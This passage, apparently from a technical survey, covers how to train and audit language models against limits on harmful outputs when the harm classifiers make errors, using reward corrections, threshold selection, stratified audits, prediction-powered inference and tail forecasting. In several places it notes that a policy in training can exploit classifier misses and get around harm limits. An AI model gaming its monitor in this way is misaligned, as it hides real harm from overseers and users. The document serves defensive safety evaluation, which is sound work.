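Accuracy rose in all six cases, but the size of the gains is uncertain. In the experiments with standard GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues also replaced the rewards without adjusting the divisor, which by their analysis should change nothing. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other. Random variation between runs can therefore be larger than the full correction's gains in the same experiments, which were 2.7 and 2.8 points. Altered answers may also be easier to reject than a policy's own mistakes,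 in which case the estimated error rates would be too low.

For Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every reward difference by 1/J. A developer could get the same best policy by keeping the raw rewards and weakening the KL penalty by a factor of J. El Mansouri et al. and Rad et al. both show that noise leads to a worse final policy when the KL penalty is fixed. In constrained training, a multiplier that can rise makes up for the weaker signal. The gains in the table therefore aren't evidence that replacing flags would help a method like Safe RLHF once its limit is correct.

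The theory of Rad and colleagues predicts that, without a KL penalty, noise only slows learning. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this by adding errors to a verifier for school mathematics problems and sampling more answers per question. The loss in accuracy persisted even with much more computation. The type of error also mattered in Rad and colleagues' experiments. With J held at 0.3, training raised accuracy by 3.2 points when all the verifier's errors were wrong rejections, but by only 1.8 points when all were wrong acceptances. For a harm classifier, wrong acceptances correspond to misses, so a correction based only on J may understate the effect of misses.

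*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the unbiased replacement with a "forward" correction, which needs only the rate of wrong rejections. The equivalent for harm needs only the false-alarm rate. Weights of 0.02 for unflagged responses and −0.98 for flagged ones average 0 for harmless responses and −0.88 for harmful ones. Training then discourages harmful responses and, on average, neither encourages nor discourages harmless ones.

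Cai and colleagues estimate the rate of wrong rejections during training by having a small language model recheck rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of the rejections is enough. When the added errors depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain over the rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

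### Errors that follow the content

All these corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether a response is harmful. But a deterministic classifier gives the same response the same flag every time, so its errors on that response do not average out. If it always misses a certain disguised recipe, the recipe always counts as −0.023, and training treats it as harmless. The corrected values may still average 1 over all harmful responses, but training adjusts each response using its own value.

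*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a similar failure by using the model's own wrong answers as references. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. The forward correction did not help, even with the true error rates. Only rechecking the references worked. Gupta and Joshi also found no test of either correction against errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

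Repairing the classifier where its errors concentrate may therefore be better than correcting for an average error rate. In Zhang's programming experiment, almost half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these cases were concentrated in certain tasks. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs. A developer could similarly find the topics where a harm classifier misses the most and retrain it on those.

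### Choosing a threshold when the labels are wrong

An unbiased correction can still leave a policy above its limit about half the time, because estimates fall on both sides of the true value. Neyman-Pearson classification is instead designed to keep the more serious type of error below a chosen level with high probability, then make the other type as rare as possible. For a harm classifier, the more serious error would usually be missing harm.

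The basic method sets the threshold using order statistics, which are values sorted by size. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure that the classifier misses at most 5% of harmful responses. The developer scores 59 responses that trusted labellers found harmful and sets the threshold at the lowest score. If more than 5% of harmful responses scored below that threshold, the chance that none of the 59 did would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With 1,000 such responses, the developer can set the threshold higher, leaving about 38 of them below it.

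Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, asked what happens if some of the labels are wrong. Let m₀ be the share of responses labelled harmful that really are, and let m₁ be the share of responses labelled harmless that are in fact harmful. Suppose m₀ is 0.95 and the classifier truly misses 5% of harmful responses and flags 2% of harmless ones. Among the responses labelled harmful, it leaves unflagged

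0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 98% = 9.65%

Most of the excess is harmless responses that the labellers marked as harmful and the classifier correctly passed. A developer who trusted the labels would lower the threshold until the measured miss rate reached 5%. The true miss rate would then be far below 5%, but the classifier would raise many more false alarms.

Yao and colleagues showed that the gap between the apparent and true miss rates is

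(1 − m₀)/(m₀ − m₁) × (flagged share of "harmful" − flagged share of "harmless")

where the quotation marks refer to the imperfect labels. In the example, with m₁ = 0.05, the gap is 0.05/0.90 × (90.35% − 6.65%) = 4.65 points, which brings 9.65% back to 5%. The method estimates this gap for each possible threshold from separate data. It subtracts the gap from the upper confidence bound on the apparent miss rate and picks the threshold with the fewest false alarms that still meets the limit.

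The theorem guarantees that the true rate of the serious error exceeds its limit with a probability of at most δ, plus terms that shrink as the samples grow. It assumes that labelling errors depend only on the true class and that the developer does not overstate how many labels are wrong. The next table shows a simulation in which 5% of the labels in each class were wrong. The limit on the serious error rate and δ, the allowed chance of exceeding it, were both 10%.

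| Assumed share of wrong labels | Limit exceeded, 200 labels per class | Limit exceeded, 2,000 labels per class | Other error, 2,000 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 26.8% |
| 3% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 23.0% |
| 5% | 7.8% | 8.7% | 20.1% |
| 7% | 13.6% | 46.2% | 17.4% |

With an assumed share of 7%, more data made violations more frequent because the threshold settled closer to a wrong value. Unbiased estimates of the share also failed, since they are often too high. Yao and colleagues therefore rely on experts for a safely low figure. They also tested a loss correction based on the same idea as the unbiased replacement. Even with the true error shares, it exceeded the limit in 99.4% of trials with 200 labels per class and in 12.7% with 2,000.

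*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) found that, with more than two classes, ignoring wrong labels can make a classifier either too strict or too lenient, so it is not always the cautious choice. The same may be true of classifiers that grade the severity of harm.

A guaranteed minimum sensitivity also bounds the policy's harm rate θ, whatever the specificity. Flagged harmful responses make up Se·θ of all responses, which can't exceed the total flag rate p, so θ is at most p/Se. If sensitivity is at least 0.95, a flag rate below 0.95% means the harm rate is below 1%. But false alarms also count toward the 0.95%, and the guarantee covers only responses like those in the labelled sample.

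### Limits that hold for every plausible error

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, studied another constraint that depends on uncertain labels. Suppose a lender's model must approve qualified applicants at similar rates in every ethnic group, but the lender's records of ethnicity are error-prone. The model can satisfy the constraint for the recorded groups while violating it for the real ones.

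Wang and colleagues proved that a constraint met for the recorded group is violated for the true group by at most γ, the total variation distance between the two groups' data distributions. The proof assumes that the constrained quantity varies by at most 1 between people. When the two groups are the same size, γ is at most the share of the true group's members who are recorded in another group.

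The worst 1% of responses is a group of this kind, and the 1% with the highest scores is its error-prone record. The two are the same size by definition. If the classifier leaves a share γ of the truly worst 1% out of the top-scored 1%, and severity runs from 0 to 10, then

CVaR(H) ≤ average true severity of the top-scored 1% + 10γ

Suppose trusted labellers give the top-scored responses an average severity of 3, and half of the truly worst responses are missing from that group. The true CVaR could then be as high as 8. To ensure that it is no higher than 8, a developer would have to keep the average severity of the top-scored responses at or below 3. The bound is wide because it allows every missed response to have severity 10 and every response wrongly included in the group to have severity 0.

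The first of Wang and colleagues' two training methods builds this worst case into the constraint by requiring the model to satisfy the limit for every distribution within distance γ of the recorded group's data. If γ is large enough, any model that meets this requirement also satisfies the true constraint.

The other method uses a small dataset with both true and recorded groups to narrow the possibilities. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants recorded in a group belong to it, and the model approves 50 of the 100. The approval rate for real members could be anywhere from 30/80, if all 20 non-members were approved, to 50/80, if they were all rejected. The model must satisfy the constraint throughout that range. Wang and colleagues prove that an idealized training algorithm comes close to the best model that meets this requirement, but the practical version has no such proof.

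They tested both methods on census and credit data, assigning 10% to 50% of people to the wrong group. Ordinary training violated the true constraints more as the errors increased, while both robust methods satisfied them on average at every error level. The robust methods had higher prediction error than ordinary training, especially the one based on γ. A model that rejects everyone also satisfies these constraints, much as a model that refuses every request can satisfy a harm limit.

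### The price of a safety margin

A plain safety margin sets a stricter limit than the developer wants. HC-RLHF uses one to allow for sampling error, but not for errors in the cost model. Wang and colleagues cite Lamy and colleagues' result that tightening the limit is enough when there are only two groups.

For harm flags, the error estimates can determine the margin. The safe choice is to assume a low false-alarm rate and a low sensitivity, since both lower the moved limit. Suppose a developer found 20 false alarms among 1,000 harmless responses and 90 flags among 100 harmful ones. The one-sided 95% lower bounds are about 1.3% for the false-alarm rate and 84% for sensitivity, which reduce the moved limit from 2.88% to 2.15%. If the original estimates of 2% and 90% were correct, the reduced limit would allow a true harm rate of only 0.17% instead of 1%. With 25,000 labeled harmless responses,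 the same method would allow about 0.76%.

The next table shows the estimated downside of meeting the limit for the policy with 2,440 flags in 100,000 responses. The estimates assume that training meets the limit by replacing randomly chosen flagged responses with refusals that the classifier passes.

| Limit on the flag rate | Harmful responses removed | Harmless answers lost | True harm rate afterwards |
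|---|---|---|---|
| 2.88% (moved) | 0 | 0 | 0.50% |
| 2.15% (moved, with margin) | 53 | 237 | 0.45% |
| 1% (not moved) | 266 | 1,174 | 0.23% |

Training removes more than four harmless answers for each harmful response it removes, although the policy met the 1% limit on true harm from the start. The actual ratio could be higher, since a policy may learn to refuse whole topics, or lower, if training can tell harmful responses from false alarms better than the flags do.

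Best-guess scores need a margin for a different reason, which is that they vary less than true severity. In the earlier normal example, where the scores explain 60% of the variance in severity, a developer who wants a true 0.99 quantile of at most 2.0 has to limit the score's 0.99 quantile to 0.775 × 2.0, or 1.55. If the score carries no information about a type of harm, no margin helps, because a stricter limit makes the policy more cautious about everything except that harm.

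### Ensembles of classifiers

A second classifier can help by removing false alarms, but only those it does not share with the first. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading language-model judges were worth only about two independent votes, because they made many of the same mistakes. The standard formula for averaging correlated votes then gives a correlation of about 0.44 between the errors of any two judges.

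The table applies that figure to two classifiers, each with 0.90 sensitivity and 0.98 specificity, and to a policy with a true harm rate of 0.5%.

| Rule for a flag | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are correct | Moved limit for 1% true harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 90% | 2.0% | 18% | 2.88% |
| Both flag, independent errors | 81% | 0.04% | 91% | 0.85% |
| Both flag, correlated errors | 85% | 0.9% | 32% | 1.74% |
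| Either flags, correlated errors | 95% | 3.1% | 13% | 4.02% |

Requiring both flags would almost eliminate false alarms if the errors were independent, but with a correlation of 0.44, more than two fifths of the false alarms remain. Training would still lose about two harmless responses for each harmful one it removed, compared with more than four with only one flag.

Averaging graded scores also helps less when classifiers share errors. In the normal example, averaging nine classifiers with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5 would lower the apparent 0.99 quantile from 2.60 to 2.36, close to the true 2.33. If shared errors make the nine worth only two independent classifiers, the quantile would fall only to 2.47. Gupta and Joshi describe a method of combining judges that accounts for shared errors, and it beat majority voting on most benchmarks. In another study, such methods closed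 at most 11% of the gap between the judges' performance and that of independent voters. Neither study used the combined judges in training.

The rule for combining the two classifiers also affects how easily a policy can get around the limit during training. If both classifiers have to flag a response, a harmful one goes undetected when either misses it. Accepting a flag from either classifier means that both have to miss it, but this produces more false alarms than using a single classifier.

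## Auditing the tail with trusted labels

Two classifiers that make the same mistakes can both rate a harmful response as safe. No rule for combining their scores will reveal the error, so someone has to read the response and label it.

Reading only the flagged responses does not solve this. In the earlier example of 100,000 responses, reviewing all 2,440 flagged ones would give the same result whether the classifier had missed 50 harmful responses, as it did, or 5,000.

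The 50 misses are among 97,560 unflagged responses, so labeling a random 1,000 of those would turn up 0.5 misses on average, and about 60% of such samples would contain none. Even finding no harmful responses in a sample of 3,000 is consistent with a harm rate of 0.1% among the unflagged responses, because at that rate about 5% of samples that size would contain none (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Whether that is good enough depends on the limit. A rate of 0.1% would mean 98 misses. Adding the 450 harmful responses among the flags would bring the total to 548, or 0.55% of all responses, so the policy would meet a 1% rate limit. A CVaR limit is harder to check. On a severity scale from 0 to 10, 98 undetected responses of severity 10 could fill almost a tenth of the worst 1% and add nearly a point to the CVaR.

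### Sampling at known rates

An audit can use a classifier's scores to choose which responses to check without assuming the scores are correct. The developer draws a fresh sample of the current policy's responses and groups them by score, by topic, and by whether two classifiers disagree. Topic is included because error rates differ between topics, and disagreement because it means at least one classifier is wrong. The developer then sets a sampling rate for each group, picks responses at random within it, and asks trusted labellers to grade them without seeing the scores. Any rate above zero is acceptable, but a group with no labels could contain any amount of harm.

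Each label counts for as many responses as it represents, which is 1 divided by the sampling rate. In this invented audit of 100,000 responses, severity is 0, 4 or 10, and topics are left out for brevity:

| Group | Responses | Labels | Weight | Severity 10: found, estimated | Severity 4: found, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 2,000 | 500 | 4 | 100, 400 | 150, 600 |
| Classifiers disagree | 8,000 | 500 | 16 | 10, 160 | 40, 640 |
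| Both scores low | 90,000 | 1,000 | 90 | 1, 90 | 3, 270 |

The estimated totals are 650 responses of severity 10 and 1,510 of severity 4. The worst 1,000 responses are therefore 650 severe and 350 moderate ones, which gives a 0.99 quantile of 4 and a CVaR of 7.9. Ignoring the weights would make both measures 10, because 5.6% of the labels have severity 10. With finer severity grades, the developer sorts the labelled responses from worst to mildest and adds up their weights until they reach 1% of all responses. The severity at that point is the quantile, and the weighted average severity up to that point is the CVaR.

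The CVaR estimate has a standard error of about 0.65. Roughly 70% of its variance comes from the low-scoring group, where a single severe response moved the estimate by 0.54. The classifier's scores still made the audit much more efficient. Spreading 2,000 labels evenly over all responses would give a standard error of 1.08, and reaching 0.65 that way would take almost three times as many labels.

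If 0.1% of the low-scoring group is severe, 37% of audits that label 1,000 responses from it will find no severe ones. The usual variance formula would then treat the group as having no sampling error. An upper bound on the severe rate is safer. After an audit finds none in 1,000 labels, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 270 severe responses, so the CVaR could be as high as 9.0 when the estimate is 7.4.

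A developer can also adjust sampling rates as labels arrive. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the developer labels one item at a time and can use all earlier labels to choose the next item. The estimate stays unbiased because the method records the probability of each choice and weights the prediction errors accordingly. The method estimates averages, so to audit a tail, a developer would apply it to the excess harm (H − η)₊ at a fixed threshold η. On eight datasets, the method was usually more efficient than an earlier one that processes items in a fixed order, but in some settings simpler methods such as uniform sampling did better.

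Its experiments mostly sample items about which the predictor is uncertain, which is risky when the aim is to find the predictor's confident mistakes. The uncertainty score that Wu and colleagues use makes a response with a 0.1% predicted chance of harm 500 times less likely to be chosen than one with a 50% chance. They mix in some uniform sampling to keep every item's chance of selection above zero, but an audit for missed harm needs a generous share of uniform sampling.

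Because training changes the classifier's errors, the developer has to repeat the audit at later checkpoints with new responses. But if each of ten independent audits has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a policy that exceeds the limit, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 40%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the developer can allow only about 0.5% per audit. Each audit then needs about 5,300 clean labels, instead of 3,000, to rule out a harm rate of 0.1%.

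### Prediction-powered inference for a quantile

The audit above uses scores only to choose responses. Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) also uses the scores of the unlabelled responses. It starts from the estimate that the predictions alone would give and corrects it using the average error on a labelled sample. In the basic version, the labels come from a random sample of the same population as the unlabelled data.

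For a quantile, the developer estimates the share of responses with a true severity of at most θ:

F̂(θ) = share of all scores ≤ θ + (share of labelled severities ≤ θ − share of labelled responses' scores ≤ θ)

The quantile at level τ is the value of θ at which F̂(θ) reaches τ. In the earlier example with normal severity and independent noise, 98.1% of scores are below 2.33. Among 1,000 labelled responses, about 990 have a true severity below 2.33 but only 981 have a score below it. The correction adds 0.9 percentage points, so the estimated 0.99 quantile is 2.33, which matches the true quantile.

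The confidence set contains every θ for which

|F̂(θ) − τ| ≤ z·√(σ_Δ²/n + σ_S²/N)

Here n is the number of labels, N is the number of unlabelled scores, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. σ_S² is the variance of the indicator that a score is at most θ, and σ_Δ² is the variance of the difference between the true indicator and the score's indicator. The method makes no assumption about the classifier's accuracy. A poor classifier increases σ_Δ², which widens the confidence set but does not bias it.

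The published algorithm searches for θ only between the lowest and highest predictions. When the scores are best guesses, this range can exclude the true quantile. For example, the partly informed classifier described earlier never gives a score above 0.4, although the true 0.99 quantile is 1. A developer should therefore search the whole severity scale.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles of gene expression, where it gave narrower intervals than using labels alone. To show that the median was above a given level, the method needed 764 labels, compared with 900 using labels alone. For an average, the share of galaxies with spiral arms, it needed 189 labels instead of 449.

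If the developer also retrains the classifier on the audit labels, the classifier will look more accurate on those responses than on new ones. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) addresses this with cross-fitting, in which each model is tested on the part of the labelled data left out of its training. The paper gives a confidence set for quantiles that has the same form as the one above.

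### Prediction-powered inference for CVaR

CVaR does not fit the original framework directly, because it is an average over ranked responses. Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *QuEst*, extended the approach to CVaR and other weighted averages of quantiles. Their estimate is

CVaR of labelled severities + c × (CVaR of all scores − CVaR of labelled responses' scores)

The bracket shows whether the labelled sample contains milder or more severe responses than the whole set. Suppose the CVaR is 2.50 for the labelled severities, 2.80 for the classifier's scores on the same responses, and 2.98 for its scores on the whole set. The labelled sample was probably too mild, so the estimate should rise. With c = 0.59, it becomes 2.50 + 0.59 × (2.98 − 2.80) ≈ 2.61.

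The weight c controls how much the estimate relies on the classifier. Its best value is the covariance between the label-based and score-based CVaR estimates from the labelled sample, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the score-based estimate. If the scores carry no information, c should be zero, which leaves only the labels. In large samples, the tuned estimate is never less precise than the estimate from labels alone.

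The normal example shows how much this helps in estimating a tail. The classifier is good, since true harm accounts for 80% of the variance in its scores. The table gives approximate standard errors for 1,000 random labels and a very large pool of scores.

| Quantity | Labels alone | Prediction-powered, c = 1 | Prediction-powered, best c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| 0.99 quantile | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.100 |
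| CVaR (worst 1%) | 0.145 | 0.128 | 0.109 |

With the best c, the estimate of the mean is as precise as one from 5,000 labels without the classifier. The equivalent is about 1,800 labels for the CVaR and only about 1,400 for the quantile. With c = 1, the quantile estimate is worse than it would be without the classifier. Tail estimates gain less because a classifier can rank responses well overall and still misorder those near the top. In this example, only 53% of the worst 1% of responses are among the 1% with the highest scores.

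*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes as the share of variance that the predictions explain. With a large unlabelled pool, the number of labels needed falls by roughly that share. For a tail limit, the relevant correlation is between the tail indicators or excesses of the scores and those of the severities, and it can be much lower than the correlation between the scores and severities themselves.

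Deng and colleagues tested their method on red-teaming, which uses prompts designed to provoke toxic answers. They estimated the average toxicity of the worst 25% of responses from eight language models. Llama-3.1-70B supplied the trusted scores, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 2,000 further responses. The combined estimates ranked the eight models more accurately than the trusted scores alone, and they generally improved as the two scorers' agreement rose. The test shows that the method can work on a tail of harm scores. However, a 25% tail contains 25 times as many responses as a 1% tail, and the test treated the larger model's scores as correct even when they were wrong.

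### When a poor classifier removes the advantage

The guarantee that tuning never hurts holds only in large samples, because the developer has to estimate c from the same scarce labels. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated how this affects estimates of a mean. If scores and labels are normally distributed, the tuned estimate beats labels alone only when the correlation between scores and labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.2 for n = 27 labels. If the developer instead estimates c on each half of the labels and applies it to the other half, the threshold rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2).

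When harm is rare, this rule greatly understates how many labels are needed. In the main example, the correlation between flags and true harm is 0.40, so the normal rule implies that 17 labels are enough for the split version. The exact formula of Mani and colleagues, which also covers yes-or-no labels, gives about 520. The covariance depends on harmful responses that the classifier flagged, and a random sample of 520 labels includes only about two of them.

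With 1,000 labels, the split version has a standard error of 0.21 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for labels alone. Setting c to 1 would double the standard error to 0.45, because false alarms make the correction so variable. The classifier is more useful for choosing what to label. If the developer spends 300 of the 1,000 labels on flagged responses and 700 on unflagged ones, the standard error of the weighted estimate falls to 0.10. (The 700 unflagged labels would usually contain no harmful response, so the developer would still need an upper bound for that group.)

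Using every label both to tune c and to make the estimate avoids the loss from splitting, but it can make the estimate seem more precise than it is. Mani and colleagues show that the usual variance estimate is then always smaller than the one for labels alone, even when the true variance is larger. In an experiment on protein data with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, the resulting confidence intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

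### How far a few wrong scores can move a quantile

A developer who has only a rough upper limit on how many scores are wrong can still bound a quantile, without assuming anything about the size or direction of the errors. Horowitz and Manski derived the bounds in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), which *Econometrica* published in 1995 as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*.

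Suppose at most a share ε of the scores differ from true harm. For any severity t, the wrong scores can move at most a share ε of responses from one side of t to the other, so

P(S ≤ t) − ε ≤ P(H ≤ t) ≤ P(S ≤ t) + ε

If t is below the score quantile at level τ − ε, then P(S ≤ t) is less than τ − ε, and P(H ≤ t) is less than τ. The true τ-quantile cannot be that low. If t is at or above the score quantile at level τ + ε, then P(H ≤ t) is at least τ, so the true quantile cannot be higher than t. The true quantile therefore lies between two score quantiles:

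score quantile at τ − ε ≤ true quantile at τ ≤ score quantile at τ + ε

For the 99th percentile and an error share of 0.5%, the bounds are the 98.5th and 99.5th percentiles of the scores. At an error share of 1%, the upper bound is the 100th percentile, the highest score the classifier gives. Above 1%, there is no upper bound, because the classifier could have given low scores to all of the truly worst 1%. Narrowing the bounds further using only the scores requires an additional assumption.

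One such assumption is that errors occur independently of a response's true harm. Horowitz and Manski call this contaminated data, and call the case without this assumption corrupted data. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) makes the same distinction. For contaminated data, the true quantile lies between the score quantiles at τ(1 − ε) and τ(1 − ε) + ε. The table shows the ranges for both cases when scores follow a standard normal distribution, whose apparent 0.99 quantile is 2.33.

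| Share of wrong scores | Any responses may be wrong | Errors unrelated to true harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.29 to 2.37 | 2.29 to 2.33 |
| 0.5% | 2.17 to 2.58 | 2.17 to 2.33 |
| 0.9% | 2.07 to 3.09 | 2.08 to 2.33 |
| 1% | 2.05 to highest score | 2.06 to 2.33 |
| 14% | 1.04 to no bound | 1.04 to 2.38 |

The last row uses the error rate of Safe RLHF's later cost models. The middle column is the relevant one because classifier errors depend on wording and topic, and training favours responses whose harm the classifier underestimates. If the errors were unrelated to harm, they could barely hide a bad tail.

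Horowitz and Manski applied both sets of bounds to US household incomes for 1989, when up to 12.1% of households had not given complete answers. With no assumption about those households' incomes, the median was between about $22,000 and $37,300. If their incomes resembled everyone else's, it was between about $25,500 and $33,000. With no assumption, the 90th percentile had no upper bound, because those households could fill the entire top 10%.

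Graded harm scores are almost never exactly right, so a developer would count a score as wrong only if it is off by more than some tolerance, such as one severity point. The bounds then widen by one point at each end. The upper bound depends only on scores that are too low, because false alarms only overstate harm. A classifier with 6% false alarms and 0.05% misses can therefore still give a useful upper bound at the 99.05th percentile.

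An audit can bound the share of responses whose harm the classifier understates by more than the tolerance. If trusted labellers check 3,000 random responses and find no such errors, the share is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% at the same confidence takes 299 random responses with no such errors. With fewer, this method gives no informative upper bound on the 99th percentile of harm.

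Horowitz and Manski's bounds also apply to measures that rise whenever harm rises across the distribution, which include CVaR. The worst case replaces a share ε of the lowest scores with the maximum severity M:

true CVaR ≤ [ εM + (1 − τ − ε) × average of the top-scored 1 − τ − ε ] / (1 − τ)

With M = 10, τ = 0.99, and highest scores that average 3, an error share of 0.1% allows a CVaR of up to 3.7, and an error share of 1% allows up to 10. The second figure is close to the true CVaR of 9 for the first model in the opening example, whose highest scores also averaged 3.

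### Labels that are missing for a reason

Developers may already have labels that they did not collect at random, such as labels for responses that users reported. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) derives CVaR bounds for this situation, measuring a predictor's worst errors when past decisions determined which outcomes were observed. For example, a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

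The method applies to yes-or-no outcomes. It compares hidden and observed cases with the same recorded features and limits how much their odds can differ. If a share p of the observed cases has the outcome, the share among the hidden cases must lie between

p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

The analyst chooses Γ ≥ 1. At Γ = 1, hidden and observed cases have the same rate. At Γ = 2, an observed rate of 50% allows a hidden rate of 33% to 67%. To get the upper CVaR bound, Mansouri assigns the highest allowed probability to whichever outcome causes the larger loss, then minimizes over η as in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. The lower bound uses the opposite assignment. Every value between the two bounds is consistent with the observations, so more data of the same kind cannot rule out any of them.

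Suppose 0.2% of a policy's labelled responses are harmful, and almost all its responses are unlabelled. If the odds of harm among unlabelled responses differ from those among labelled ones by at most a factor of Γ = 3, the policy's true harm rate is between 0.07% and 0.6%, and the CVaR of yes-or-no harm at the 0.99 level is between 0.07 and 0.6. At Γ = 6, the harm rate could be as high as 1.2%, and the CVaR could be 1. The policy is certain to meet a 1% limit on the harm rate only if the odds of harm are at most about five times as high among unlabelled responses as among labelled ones.

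The method can be used for rare harm only if every kind of response had some chance of being labelled. If the features include the score, data from a review of flagged responses alone doesn't meet this condition. Also, if none of the labelled responses of some kind is harmful, the formula sets the hidden rate for that kind to zero for any finite Γ. The bounds would therefore exclude disguised harm that no reviewer has found.

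Mansouri's simulations separate this ambiguity from ordinary sampling error. Increasing the observations from 1,000 to 100,000 reduced the average width of the 95% intervals from 0.61 to 0.15. But the bounds themselves stayed 0.095 apart, because the extra data came from the same selective process.

Recovering some of the hidden labels narrows the bounds, and some labels are worth more than others. A label's value is the width of the range of probabilities still possible for the outcome, multiplied by how much the outcome would change the loss above η. With η at severity 4, labeling a response that would have severity 10 if harmful is worth six times as much as labeling one that would have severity 5, if their chances of harm are equally uncertain and the labels cost the same.

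Mansouri tested this rule by using it to bound the CVaR of a default predictor's worst 5% of errors, on loans with known repayment outcomes. In each of 20 runs, about 55% of the outcomes were hidden in a way that depended on whether borrowers had repaid. Using the rule to choose about 16% of the hidden labels to recover removed a median 61% of the estimated gap between the bounds at a fixed threshold, compared with 16% when the same number were chosen at random.

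This is good evidence for targeting labels, but narrower bounds are useful only if they contain the true value. In a related test, the analysis used the correct limit of Γ = 3, yet the estimated intervals contained the true CVaR in only 11 to 14 of the 20 repetitions. Widening them to allow for sampling variation raised this to 19 or 20. With Γ below 2, the unwidened intervals never contained the true CVaR. A developer who underestimates how much the unlabelled responses differ from the labelled ones could therefore trust an interval that excludes the true CVaR. Labelling a random sample of the unlabelled responses avoids having to guess this difference.

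### Extrapolating to responses nobody has seen

A deployed model may receive millions of prompts, so an audit of a few thousand responses may contain none of the worst cases. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict those cases by extrapolation. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model produces a specified harmful behaviour, and convert it to the score

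ψ = −log(−log p)

Even a prompt that almost never causes the behaviour has a score, so the method works even when no test response is harmful. The next step is to plot the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed each score. This plot is often nearly straight at the highest scores, and extending the line predicts the highest score among many more prompts.

Suppose one test prompt in 100 scores above −2.5, a 0.0005% probability of the behaviour, and one in 1,000 scores above −2, a probability of 0.06%. Each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.5 to the score. If this trend continues, one prompt in a million will score above −0.5 and cause the behaviour at least 19% of the time.

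Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested this forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset, where the behaviour was beginning a response with an offensive word. The forecast under-predicted the highest score for all eleven language models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050 others and was too low by a factor of about 60.

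They could calculate the probability of an offensive first word exactly, so these failures came from the extrapolation, not from classifier errors. Schwarzer and Niekum give two reasons why a forecast can be too low. The scores may rise faster than a straight line as prompts become rarer, or the test set may lack the rare kind of prompt that matters most. If one prompt in 100,000 uses a new jailbreak, a test set of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including it, while a million users' prompts would include about ten. Random error in the fitted line usually makes the forecast too high, but in these tests it did not offset the other two effects.

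A harm classifier would add its own errors. If it misses disguised harm, the estimate of p will be too low for the prompts that cause it, and the error will affect the forecast made from the fitted line.

Other ways of estimating the far tail also depend on the test prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a probability of harm above a chosen level. If a share G of prompts is at or below that level, the chance is 1 − Gⁿ, and the method estimates G from a test set. If none of 1,000 test prompts exceeds the level, the estimated chance is zero for any n. But the true share above the level could be 0.3%, and 1,000 new prompts would then have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

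Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the highest scores allows the tail to curve, but needs checks of its own. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes specifying these checks in advance, including whether the distribution fits and whether the estimated shape is stable across thresholds.

Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tuned the model to make its scores follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, a version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared forecast error on new sets of prompts by a factor of 3.2. They warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk, and recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training. For a tail limit, those measurements could be trusted labels on a random sample of the trained model's responses, including low-scoring ones.
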